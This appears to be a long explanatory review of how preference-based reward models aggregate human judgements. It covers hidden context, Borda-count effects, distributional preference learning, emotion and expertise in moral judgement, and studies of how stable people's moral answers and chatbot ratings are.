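It also doesn't record how strong their views are. Suppose the full answer is better than the refusal by 1 unit if the user is a nurse, and worse by 10 units if the user is the teenager. Its average value relative to the refusal, taken over the respondents, is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so the refusal is much better.

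Even this average uses the wrong proportions, because it counts the users respondents imagined instead of those who send the message. If 95% of the senders are nurses, the average becomes 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, and the full answer is better after all. The break-even point is 10 nurses for every teenager, or about 91% nurses. Asking more respondents would not reveal the real proportion. Including the user's situation in the comparison would help more, because the reward model could then learn separate scores for nurses and teenagers.

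### A hidden election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data the reward model learns from. It includes the user a respondent imagines, who the respondent is, which instructions they followed and any random error in their judgement.

Their own example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, even though the students who need it lose a lot as a result.

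Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. The candidate with the most points wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of replies comes up equally often, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

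With two replies, the Borda count picks the majority's choice, but with three it can pick a reply that most respondents don't rank first. Suppose the developer adds a cautious reply, which gives only the dose printed on the packet and the helpline number. Respondents who imagine a nurse prefer the full answer, then the cautious reply, then the refusal. Those who imagine the teenager prefer the cautious reply, then the refusal, then the full answer.

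| Reply | Points from each of the 60 who imagine a nurse | Points from each of the 40 who imagine a teenager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| Cautious reply | 1 | 2 | 140 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 40 |

The cautious reply wins, although 60% of respondents prefer the full answer to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such departures from the majority's view among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. Without the refusal, the full answer would beat the cautious reply by 60 to 40, so the order of these two replies depends on whether the developer included the refusal, which nobody ranks first.

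The reward model behaves like this because it ranks replies by their total win rate across comparisons. The full answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative, for a total of 120%. The cautious reply wins 40% against the full answer and 100% against the refusal, for a total of 140%. No set of single scores can match all these percentages, but in the best fit each reply's predicted percentages always add up to its actual total, so a reply with a higher total gets a higher score. Here the cautious reply scores about 0.3 higher than the full answer, so the model predicts that about 58% of people will choose the cautious reply over the full answer, when 40% do.

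That might be a good outcome here, since everyone finds the cautious reply acceptable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over strongly supported ones. But a compromise can please nobody. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives the example of two people with opposite tastes in coffee, whose pooled answers lead a model to serve them both lukewarm coffee that neither enjoys.

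The rule also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60 respondents who favour the full answer pretended to like the cautious reply least, its total would fall from 140 to 80 and the full answer would win.

### What comparisons leave out

Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned scores still rank replies by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each reply independently. Ordinary carelessness may have roughly this effect. The painkiller question is different, because who the user is affects the value of the full answer far more than the value of the refusal.

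They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the two-reply version of the painkiller question, for example, the full answer's average advantage over the refusal is −3.4 if it is worse for the teenager by 10 units, but 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 if it is worse by only half a unit. Respondents would split 60–40 in both cases, so the data would be identical even though the better reply is different.

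Recent work tries to infer the missing strength of a preference from other behaviour. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proposes repeating a comparison in the same context, since someone who sees a larger difference should choose more consistently. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses how quickly people answer. Both methods need a known link between behaviour and the strength of a preference, but people can also answer quickly and consistently about trivial things.

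It isn't clear that a developer should weight answers by strength of preference anyway. Doing so would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to find where hidden context is affecting the answers. The method gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, the range is a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The predicted probability that one reply beats another is the chance that a random draw from the first reply's curve is higher than a random draw from the second's. Training adjusts the curves until these predictions fit the data.

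In the painkiller example, the cautious reply always beats the refusal. If each reply had a single score, the full answer should do noticeably better against the refusal than against the cautious reply, but it wins 60% of the time against both. A very wide curve of scores for the full answer can nearly reproduce this pattern, because a score drawn at random from it will usually be far above both alternatives or far below both. The width is a sign that something outside the data is changing people's answers.

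Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged some pairs of replies by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They did not give the model the criterion used for each pair. The replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture.

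A developer would find it harder to interpret such a figure without separate datasets to compare. A second version of the method, which does not assume a bell curve, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so 0.53 indicated mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other.

The ranges can also make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful replies, and checked whether reward models scored the harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range instead reduced this to 20% with the bell curve and 13% with the other version. The models' accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

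For the painkiller question, this would rank the full answer below the refusal for everyone, including the nurse. A wide range shows that answers conflict, but the conflict could come from a missing fact or a real difference in values. The developer could find out which by asking again and stating who the user is. If nearly everyone then gives the nurse the full answer and refuses it to the teenager, the original disagreement was about who was asking.

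## How emotion and reasoning shape moral answers

Respondents who know who is asking about the painkiller may still disagree, because one relies on a feeling and another works through the likely consequences. Irving and Askell wanted AI systems to learn from some combination of quick judgement and slow deliberation. To choose the combination, a developer needs to know what feeling and reasoning each contribute to a moral answer, and psychologists disagree about that.

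### Verdicts and reasons

Many psychologists distinguish fast thinking, which is automatic and takes little effort, from slow thinking, which is deliberate and tiring. Lawrence Kohlberg, whose work dominated research on moral judgement until about 1990, thought such judgements came mainly from slow reasoning. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that a quick intuition usually produces the verdict and that reasoning follows, mostly to justify it.

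Haidt's best-known example is a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people immediately say this is wrong. They then offer reasons the story has already ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects, and often keep their verdict even when they have no reasons left to give. If Haidt is right, a developer who asks respondents to explain their choices may collect reasons that had little to do with how they chose.

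In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine replies that reasoning can interrupt a quick judgement, and that some quick judgements come from earlier reasoning that has become automatic. For example, a nurse who once thought hard about which callers to trust may now decide in a second. There is also evidence that people who seem to follow their disgust are really thinking about harm. Royzman and colleagues asked people about dilemmas in which someone could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest. The answers depended more on which option people thought would do less harm than on whether they felt more disgust or more sympathy.

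Joshua Greene's dual-process theory gives feeling and reasoning separate roles. Greene studied sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. But most would refuse to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. Greene argues that the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotional reaction against it, which people need slow reasoning to override. In 2001, Greene and colleagues reported that dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and that people who approved of the harmful act took longer to answer.

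McGuire and colleagues reanalysed those response times in 2009 and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harmful act. Bago and De Neys later asked people for an immediate answer and then a considered one, and most of those who favoured the sacrifice in their considered answer had already favoured it in their first. Kahane and colleagues questioned whether people who favour the sacrifice are thinking about the greater good, since willingness to sacrifice one person was not associated with more concern for strangers elsewhere. A developer therefore can't assume that response time shows whether someone was counting lives or following their feelings.

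### Feelings unrelated to the case

Whether emotion distorts an answer depends partly on what caused the emotion. Incidental emotion is unrelated to the case, like disgust at a bad smell in the room. Integral emotion is a response to the case itself, like horror at the screams in Sauter and Schirmer's hostage dilemma. Almost everyone would agree that a smell should not affect a judgement about whether shoplifting is wrong, so if incidental emotion changes moral answers, it is a clear source of error.

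Most experiments on how emotion affects moral judgement have used disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain that disgust allows a cleaner test than anger, which usually involves a belief that somebody has done wrong. Rotten food can disgust people even when nobody is to blame. In the first published experiment, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. These people judged misdeeds more harshly when the description contained that word. Other researchers got similar results with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk and a film scene of a drug addict searching a public toilet. The desk and the film affected only people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

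Disgust makes people's moral judgements only very slightly harsher, if at all. Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments, 19 of them unpublished, and found an average effect of d = 0.11. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve and half of people in a neutral mood would condemn an act, an effect of this size means that about 54% of disgusted people would.

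Even the estimate of 0.11 may be too high. The effect was 0.17 in published experiments and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. Landy and Goodwin used the lopsided published results to estimate that ten studies were missing. With these filled in, the effect was −0.01, though the margin of error, from −0.12 to 0.10, still allows for a slight effect. They also point out that people made to sit at a filthy desk might disapprove of the experimenter, which could make their other judgements harsher. If so, some of the 0.11 came from this disapproval instead of disgust.

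Unpleasant tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgements more than pictures or memories did, partly because of one experiment with a bitter drink. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz found in 2011 that people who drank it judged misdeeds far more harshly than people who drank water (d = 1.09) or something sweet (d = 1.22). An effect of 1.09 would raise the share of people condemning an act from 50% to 86%. But the experiment had only 57 participants.

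Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in 11 studies at eight universities. They randomly gave each person water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive, to drink in one go. They told participants the study was about how arm movements affect judgement. Participants then rated the wrongness of acts such as shoplifting, taking bribes or eating one's own dead dog, with a second drink halfway through. The bitters did disgust them, scoring 5.8 out of 7 on average. The table shows average wrongness ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The original study's figures come from the lecture notes *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*.

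| Drink | Original experiment | Repeated experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| Water | 61.6 | 68.9 |
| Sweet | 59.6 | 71.3 |

People who drank the bitter drink were slightly harsher than those who drank water, but slightly more lenient than those who drank the sweet punch. Among participants who had not guessed any part of the hypothesis, the bitter drink led to harsher ratings than water (72.4 versus 67.9). However, the sweet punch had nearly the same effect (72.2), so disgust is an unlikely explanation. People's ratings of the six stories were only loosely related, which makes a small effect harder to detect, but no single story showed the predicted pattern either.

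A newer analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), came to the opposite conclusion. It combined 101 studies and found an average effect of 0.40, or 0.30 for studies of passing feelings of disgust alone. But it included only peer-reviewed studies, which worsens any bias towards publishing positive results, and it left out the repeated bitter-drink experiments. Nearly half of its studies were correlational, showing for example that people who are easily disgusted have stricter moral views. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2017) found that such people also make more extreme judgements about competence and beauty, so they may simply react strongly to most things.

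Landy and Goodwin's estimate is the better guide to whether disgust from an unrelated source makes people's moral judgements harsher. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports that two later experiments, with 87 and 510 people, gave substantial evidence of no effect, which supports their estimate. A developer doesn't need to worry much about a bad smell in the office where raters work, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether tiredness or anger affects raters' answers.

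### Feelings about the case itself

These results are much weaker evidence about integral emotion. Someone's revulsion at a story of cruelty could strongly affect their verdict even if a bitter drink has no effect on it. *Moral Intuitions and Emotions* cites experiments by Tracy and colleagues (2019) that come closer to testing this. The researchers gave some participants ginger, which settles the stomach, instead of adding disgust from an unrelated source. Those participants judged some moderately disgusting acts less harshly, which suggests that their verdicts normally depend partly on feeling sick at the thought of the act.

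It is hard to call that part an error without deciding what makes the act wrong. If the act is wrong because it hurts someone, the reader's disgust should make no difference. But if treating a dead body with contempt is wrong in itself, disgust might be how people notice that it is wrong.

Integral emotion is also harder to remove. A developer can ventilate a room, but to keep a question about hostages from upsetting anyone, they would have to leave out much of what happens to hostages. A more detailed description can change people's answers, as the hostages' screams did, but a bare one isn't neutral either, because it gives respondents less reason to feel anything about the victims.

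### Whether expertise removes the problem

One possible solution is to ask people who are good at moral reasoning. Professional philosophers should be good candidates, since they learn to tell relevant details from irrelevant ones and many have spent years on these dilemmas. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether this expertise protects them from order effects, in which people's answers depend on the order in which they read the cases.

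Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral cases in different orders to philosophers and two comparison groups, and the order affected all three groups about equally. Some of the cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to kill as a means to the same good. The doctrine would allow someone to divert the trolley but not to push the man. After the philosophers had judged the cases, they were asked whether they accepted general principles like this one, and their answers also depended substantially on the order of the cases.

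Suppose a philosopher reads the footbridge case first and says that pushing the man is wrong. Diverting the trolley may then look like another way to kill one person to save five, so the philosopher judges it more harshly and sees no need for a doctrine that distinguishes the two cases. A philosopher who starts with the diversion may approve of it, reject the push, and then accept the doctrine because it explains the difference. Both have reasoned carefully and consistently. Skill at reasoning could even strengthen this order effect if it makes people more determined to fit their second answer to their first.

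In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) looked for anything that would reduce the influence of order and wording on people's judgments. They compared philosophers with other academics on trolley cases and a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. According to the passages quoted in *Philosophy professors fail on basic philosophy problems*, 94% of the philosophers had doctorates. Yet order and wording affected them about as much as they affected similarly educated people in other fields.

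Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions or descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were no smaller among people who already knew the trolley problem, reported a stable opinion about it beforehand, or claimed expertise on the issues involved. This is a problem for the hope that people will converge on their real values if they have more time, though a short pause in a survey is far from the unlimited reflection that Irving and Askell had in mind.

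Expertise may still help a little. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, notes that later studies confirmed the order effects. But it also describes a test of five biases in which expert ethicists did slightly better than other people in some cases. Trolley problems are also unusually hard, since philosophers invented them to set plausible principles against each other, so experts might be much more consistent on ordinary questions, such as whether to lie about a friend's novel.

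Developers can reduce the damage by randomising the order of questions, so that no one order dominates the data. But as with the two wordings of the disease problem, this only averages the answers. Neither developers nor the philosophers can say which order brought people closer to what they value.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Real decisions about scarce organs are less artificial than trolley problems. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how to choose between patients who need a kidney. Each participant imagined joining a hospital committee, said which facts about a patient should count, and then thought aloud while comparing three pairs of patients. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which people often changed their answers.

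Participants often disagreed about how the same fact should affect their decisions. Many wanted to favour patients with dependents, but one objected that having dependents "doesn't mean they're going to take care of the kidney". Another thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents, but not whether they had one child or two, because the suffering would be enormous in both cases. Ten participants used thresholds like this or varied the weight they gave the numbers in some other way.

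When different facts favoured different patients, people simplified the decision. Some ignored small differences, then chose based on the single fact that seemed most important. Others gave each patient points. One participant looked first at the years of life a patient would gain, and considered the number of dependents only if the years were close.

A reward model may be unable to learn that rule, even though it sounds sensible. Suppose "close" means within four years. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, patient B would gain 13 years and has one, and patient C would gain 16 years and has none. The rule picks A over B, and B over C, because the years are close and the number of dependents decides. But it picks C over A, because a six-year difference is not close. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If the three comparisons were equally common, a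 Bradley–Terry model would give all three patients the same score and predict a 50% chance for each choice, although the participant would be certain of every one. The participant might want to change the rule if they saw that their choices form a circle, but a series of separate clicks would not show them this.

Thinking aloud also changed some people's minds. Four participants reversed an opinion about which facts matter, including one who had dismissed patients' working hours and later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some of them said more information about the patients could change their answer. These people seem to have been working out their views during the interview, as theories of constructed preference predict.

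Afterwards, the interviewers described five ways of deciding and asked how well each matched what the participants had done. Most chose weighing the facts as the best match and ranked going with their gut lower. This is weaker evidence against Haidt than it seems, because an interviewer who asks for reasons tends to hear reasons, and people may prefer to think that they weighed the facts when someone's life was at stake. The participants could say which facts weighed more, but not how much more, and Keswani and colleagues found that many confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. One participant had a clear reason for a choice and still said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

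### Emotion as error or as evidence of value

The participants also disagreed about whether feelings belong in such a decision. Some who were inclined to favour patients with dependents worried that this preference came from their own experience as parents, and hoped that an AI system would be more objective. One liked the idea that a computer could "do the cold math" and spare people the guilt. Another thought that an AI system without empathy would be "the scariest" possibility, because it might stop treating a person's life as valuable.

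Those who see emotion as an error can point out that people have often been disgusted by things that hurt nobody. Salvo and colleagues cite several studies that link disgust to prejudice against gay people. A model trained on such reactions would learn the prejudice, and more answers from equally disgusted people would make it more confident. Greene argues that emotional reactions are especially unreliable on unfamiliar problems, where neither evolution nor experience has been able to correct them. These problems would include many of the questions people might want an AI system to answer.

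On the opposing view, people often recognise what matters to them through their feelings. Someone who felt nothing on hearing that a child would lose a parent might understand all the facts and still miss what is bad about it. Some philosophers defend even disgust. Plakias argues that disgust at wrongdoing can protect a community by discouraging people from copying it, much as disgust at rotten food protects them from disease. This could explain why disgust is useful, but it doesn't show that the acts people find disgusting are wrong, since disgust would protect a bad norm just as well.

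A developer's view of emotion's role in moral judgement affects which answers they keep. Suppose 100 people choose between two kidney patients. One has a young child and would gain ten years of life, and the other has no dependents and would gain twenty. Sixty people choose the parent, so the parent scores about 0.41 higher. When asked why, 25 of the 60 say they couldn't stop imagining the child at the funeral. A developer who considers this an error might discard their answers, leaving 35 for the parent and 40 for the other patient. The parent would then score about 0.13 lower, and the model would favour the other patient.

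A developer who treats emotion as evidence of value would keep those 25 answers and might worry more about the answers favouring the other patient. If 15 of those came from people who compared only the years and never thought about the child, discarding them would leave 60 answers for the parent and 25 for the other patient, and the parent would score about 0.88 higher. Both developers could say they had removed only low-quality data.

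The two developers would also collect different answers. The first might describe the patients in a table of numbers, ask people to wait before answering, and keep only the later answer if they changed their minds. The second might include a paragraph about each patient's life and keep the first answer too, in case people had talked themselves out of something they cared about. But if the paragraphs described one patient's child and left out the other patient's friends and plans, they would make the parent's case more vivid without showing that it was stronger.

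A better approach is to ask respondents whether they stand by the feeling. A participant who says, "I favoured the parent because I am one, and that isn't fair", gives a reason to discount the answer, while one who says that the child's loss is exactly what should count gives a reason to keep it. Wanting to avoid guilt is a separate case, because people can feel guilty about a choice they would still defend.

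This approach lets respondents judge which of their own feelings count, so the developer doesn't have to decide for everyone. But if Haidt is right, some people will defend whatever they happened to feel. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that the order in which philosophers read cases can affect even the principles they use to judge their reactions.

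## Whether people give the same answer twice

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) explain why it matters whether moral answers last by contrasting them with choices about food. A diner can order pasta one day and pizza the next without anyone objecting, but someone who calls capital punishment wrong on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, seems to have made a mistake on one of the two days. A developer who asks each question only once can't tell whether the answers last, and could train a reward model on an answer that the person would reverse the next day.

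### Measuring stability

Response stability is how often a person gives their most frequent answer when a researcher repeats the same question. Someone who chooses patient A over patient B in eight sessions out of ten is 80% stable, and so is someone who chooses patient B in eight. With two options, the lowest possible score is 50%, because one of them must receive at least half of the answers.

A stability score is the share of a person's answers that match the one they give most often. When a question has two options, even random answers usually score above 50%. Ten coin tosses, for example, often give six or seven of one side. The average score for random answers is 75% with two repetitions, about 62% with ten and 59% with twenty, so a stability score means little without the number of repetitions.

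Many studies ask a question twice and report how often the two answers match. This figure is lower than the share of times a person gives their more common answer. For example, if someone has an 86% chance of choosing patient A over patient B each time, independently of their other answer, their two answers will match 76% of the time (0.86 × 0.86 for A twice, plus 0.14 × 0.14 for B twice).

Asking each person the same question repeatedly can distinguish the three groups in the Bradley–Terry example, which all split 75 to 25 in favour of option A when each person answers once. The table shows each group's average stability over ten repetitions.

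| Group | Average stability |
|---|---|
| 100 people who each choose A 75% of the time | 75% |
| 75 people who always choose A and 25 who always choose B | 100% |
| 50 people who always choose A and 50 who toss a coin | 81% |

The two groups have similar averages, 75% and 81%, but individual scores would tell them apart. In the group where half the people answer by tossing a coin, the other half score exactly 100%.

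### How often people change their answers

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked the same people which of two patients should get a kidney. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger study. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the facts so that people would be less likely to recognise a pair. The results cover only the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger. If careless people were more likely to drop out, stability in the full samples would have been lower.

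In the larger study, average stability was about 99% on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86–88% on three controversial pairs. In one controversial pair, patient A had an elderly dependant and had waited two years longer, while patient B would gain 20 years of life, compared with 10 for patient A, and could work twice as many hours. Answers split 53 to 47. If everyone had tossed a coin, the split would have been similar, but average stability would have been about 59% instead of 86%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly steady, opposing views. Still, only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

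Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with more people and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 people they recruited, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, these people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time on average. Someone answering by coin toss would have done so about 34–38% of the time. Answers were most consistent when almost every fact favoured the same patient.

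People also change their answers about more familiar philosophical cases. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again about a week later with the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Those who crossed moved 3.6 points on average, so most had not just shifted slightly around the middle.

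In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that answers to such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general moral questionnaires, even though the dilemmas set strong moral concerns against each other, which might have made answers unusually unstable.

There is less evidence about comparisons of chatbot replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge 75 pairs of replies to their own past queries, then judge them again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases, the rate expected of someone who picks their favourite 80% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few answers, chance could explain that difference. The paper nevertheless tests its reward model only on the "much better" answers, which makes the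 data cleaner but leaves out the comparisons people found close.

### Why hard questions get less stable answers

Carelessness doesn't explain most of the instability in the kidney studies. Someone who sometimes clicks at random would do so on easy pairs as well as hard ones, but participants were 99% stable on the easy pairs. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues also asked people to confirm each choice, and people changed fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated pairs. People weren't rushing when they departed from their usual answer either. On the controversial pair described above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they did so, compared with 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

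The number of facts to compare doesn't explain it either. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five facts, just as they did in the controversial pairs.

A better explanation is that people change their answers when a decision is close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, which gave every fact a weight and every patient a total score. On the controversial pairs, participants' answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The method may have produced some of this correlation, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same repeated answers. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights from the other comparisons, and they also found that answers were less stable on close decisions.

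If the Bradley–Terry model is right, people should change their answers more often when they see two patients as nearly equal. Someone who chooses one patient 86% of the time has a gap of ln(86/14), or about 1.8, between the two patients' scores, and someone who does so 99% of the time has a gap of about 4.6. A developer who discards unstable answers as mistakes would therefore lose evidence of how close the scores are and make the remaining preferences look stronger than they are.

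Close decisions are also especially informative. To learn how many extra years of life outweigh having a dependant, a developer needs answers about patients near the point where a participant would switch from one to the other. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these answers are the most likely to vary. They add that some participants may be indifferent between the patients, and so could choose differently on different days without changing their view.

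### Whether people change how they decide

Six repeated pairs are too few to show much about how a person generally decides. Boerstler and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, the models agreed about 80% of the time.

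That leaves 20% disagreement, but more than half of it could come from estimating a model from so few answers. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule with no wavering, models trained on different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time. The remaining nine percentage points could come from people changing their approach between sessions, or from people keeping the same approach but wavering on close calls.

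Models of different people agreed 73% of the time, only slightly less often than models of the same person, which surprised Boerstler and colleagues. This comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because they trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions. Those models therefore had much more data and presumably less random error. Models trained on one session per person would be a fairer comparison.

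Keswani and colleagues found better evidence that some people's approach changes over time. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models trained on them agreed. By the same argument Converse made about political surveys, purely random wavering would reduce agreement as much after two days as after eight. But the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The drift may vary between people. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median by how stable their answers were and, separately, by how similar their models were from one session to the next.

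| | Similar models | Changing models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. The 55 people with unstable answers but similar models kept using many facts in much the same way. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable also used many facts, but the weights they gave them changed considerably. The study reports that this group's total change in weights grew strongly over the sessions. This growth is weak evidence of drift, because the total adds up every change since the first session and so can never fall, even if the changes are random.

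This instability makes people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for those who were unstable on both measures than for those stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, since no model can predict random changes in a person's answers. But in three out of four tests, the individual models for the unstable group also became less accurate as people answered more questions after training. Random wavering at a constant rate wouldn't cause that, so some of these models were probably going out of date within days.

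### Ratings that contradict each other

Most of these studies asked people about imaginary life-and-death decisions. Raters of chatbot conversations often judge something much less important. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictory scores in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful various prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100.

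Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types, including non-attitudes and constructed preferences. They apply these types to 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave different scores to the same reply.

| Type | What the score reflects | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
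| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that leaders of insurrections can't be good people scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

They suggest excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, treating constructed preferences with caution, fixing the task where it produces artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

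The percentages do not show how common each type is in PRISM, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose these 44 cases for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. Someone with a settled view would normally give similar scores both times and be left out of the sample, so it is unsurprising that only one case counted as genuine.

The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They counted a case as a non-attitude largely because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in this category, which follows almost directly from the criterion. The researchers may well be right about "Hello", but the cases matched on the prompt, the reply and the model, not on the rest of the conversation, and a rater could find a standard greeting good in one conversation and dull in another.

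To estimate how common contradictions are, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs in which the same person had responded to very similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (20%), and in 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%).

Only 65 of the 136 pairs from PRISM involved the same reply. People can reasonably give different scores to different replies, so many of these differences are not contradictions. The result also depends heavily on how the researchers count pairs. In one of their robustness checks, which used the same similarity threshold and covered 43,933 pairs from PRISM, the rate was 55%.

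The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations came from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves thought the two prompts in four of those pairs deserved different scores. In one pair, one prompt is a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, while its supposed match is a request for the cat's injuries and decline over several days. The software treated them as similar because they are about the same subject, but the difference matters for judging harm.

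The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are better evidence. On these, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a prompt asking how to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a prompt asking how to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

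Ghafouri and colleagues regard the two requests as identical, but raters considered the one about power output less harmful, giving it an average score of 65 compared with 80 for the other. Perhaps it made some of them think of a reckless engineer instead of a saboteur. They would then be responding to meaning as well as wording, although this would hardly justify a score of 0 for disabling a reactor's safety systems.

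Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent half of raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. In an appendix, they report that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half voted, without explaining how these numbers relate to the 18.6%. Removing half the raters at random would be the natural comparison, because that would also change some verdicts on borderline prompts.

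A bigger problem is that this measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated questions. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped different prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They then compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much a random selection of the same rater's scores varied. They treated less variation within a theme as greater consistency.

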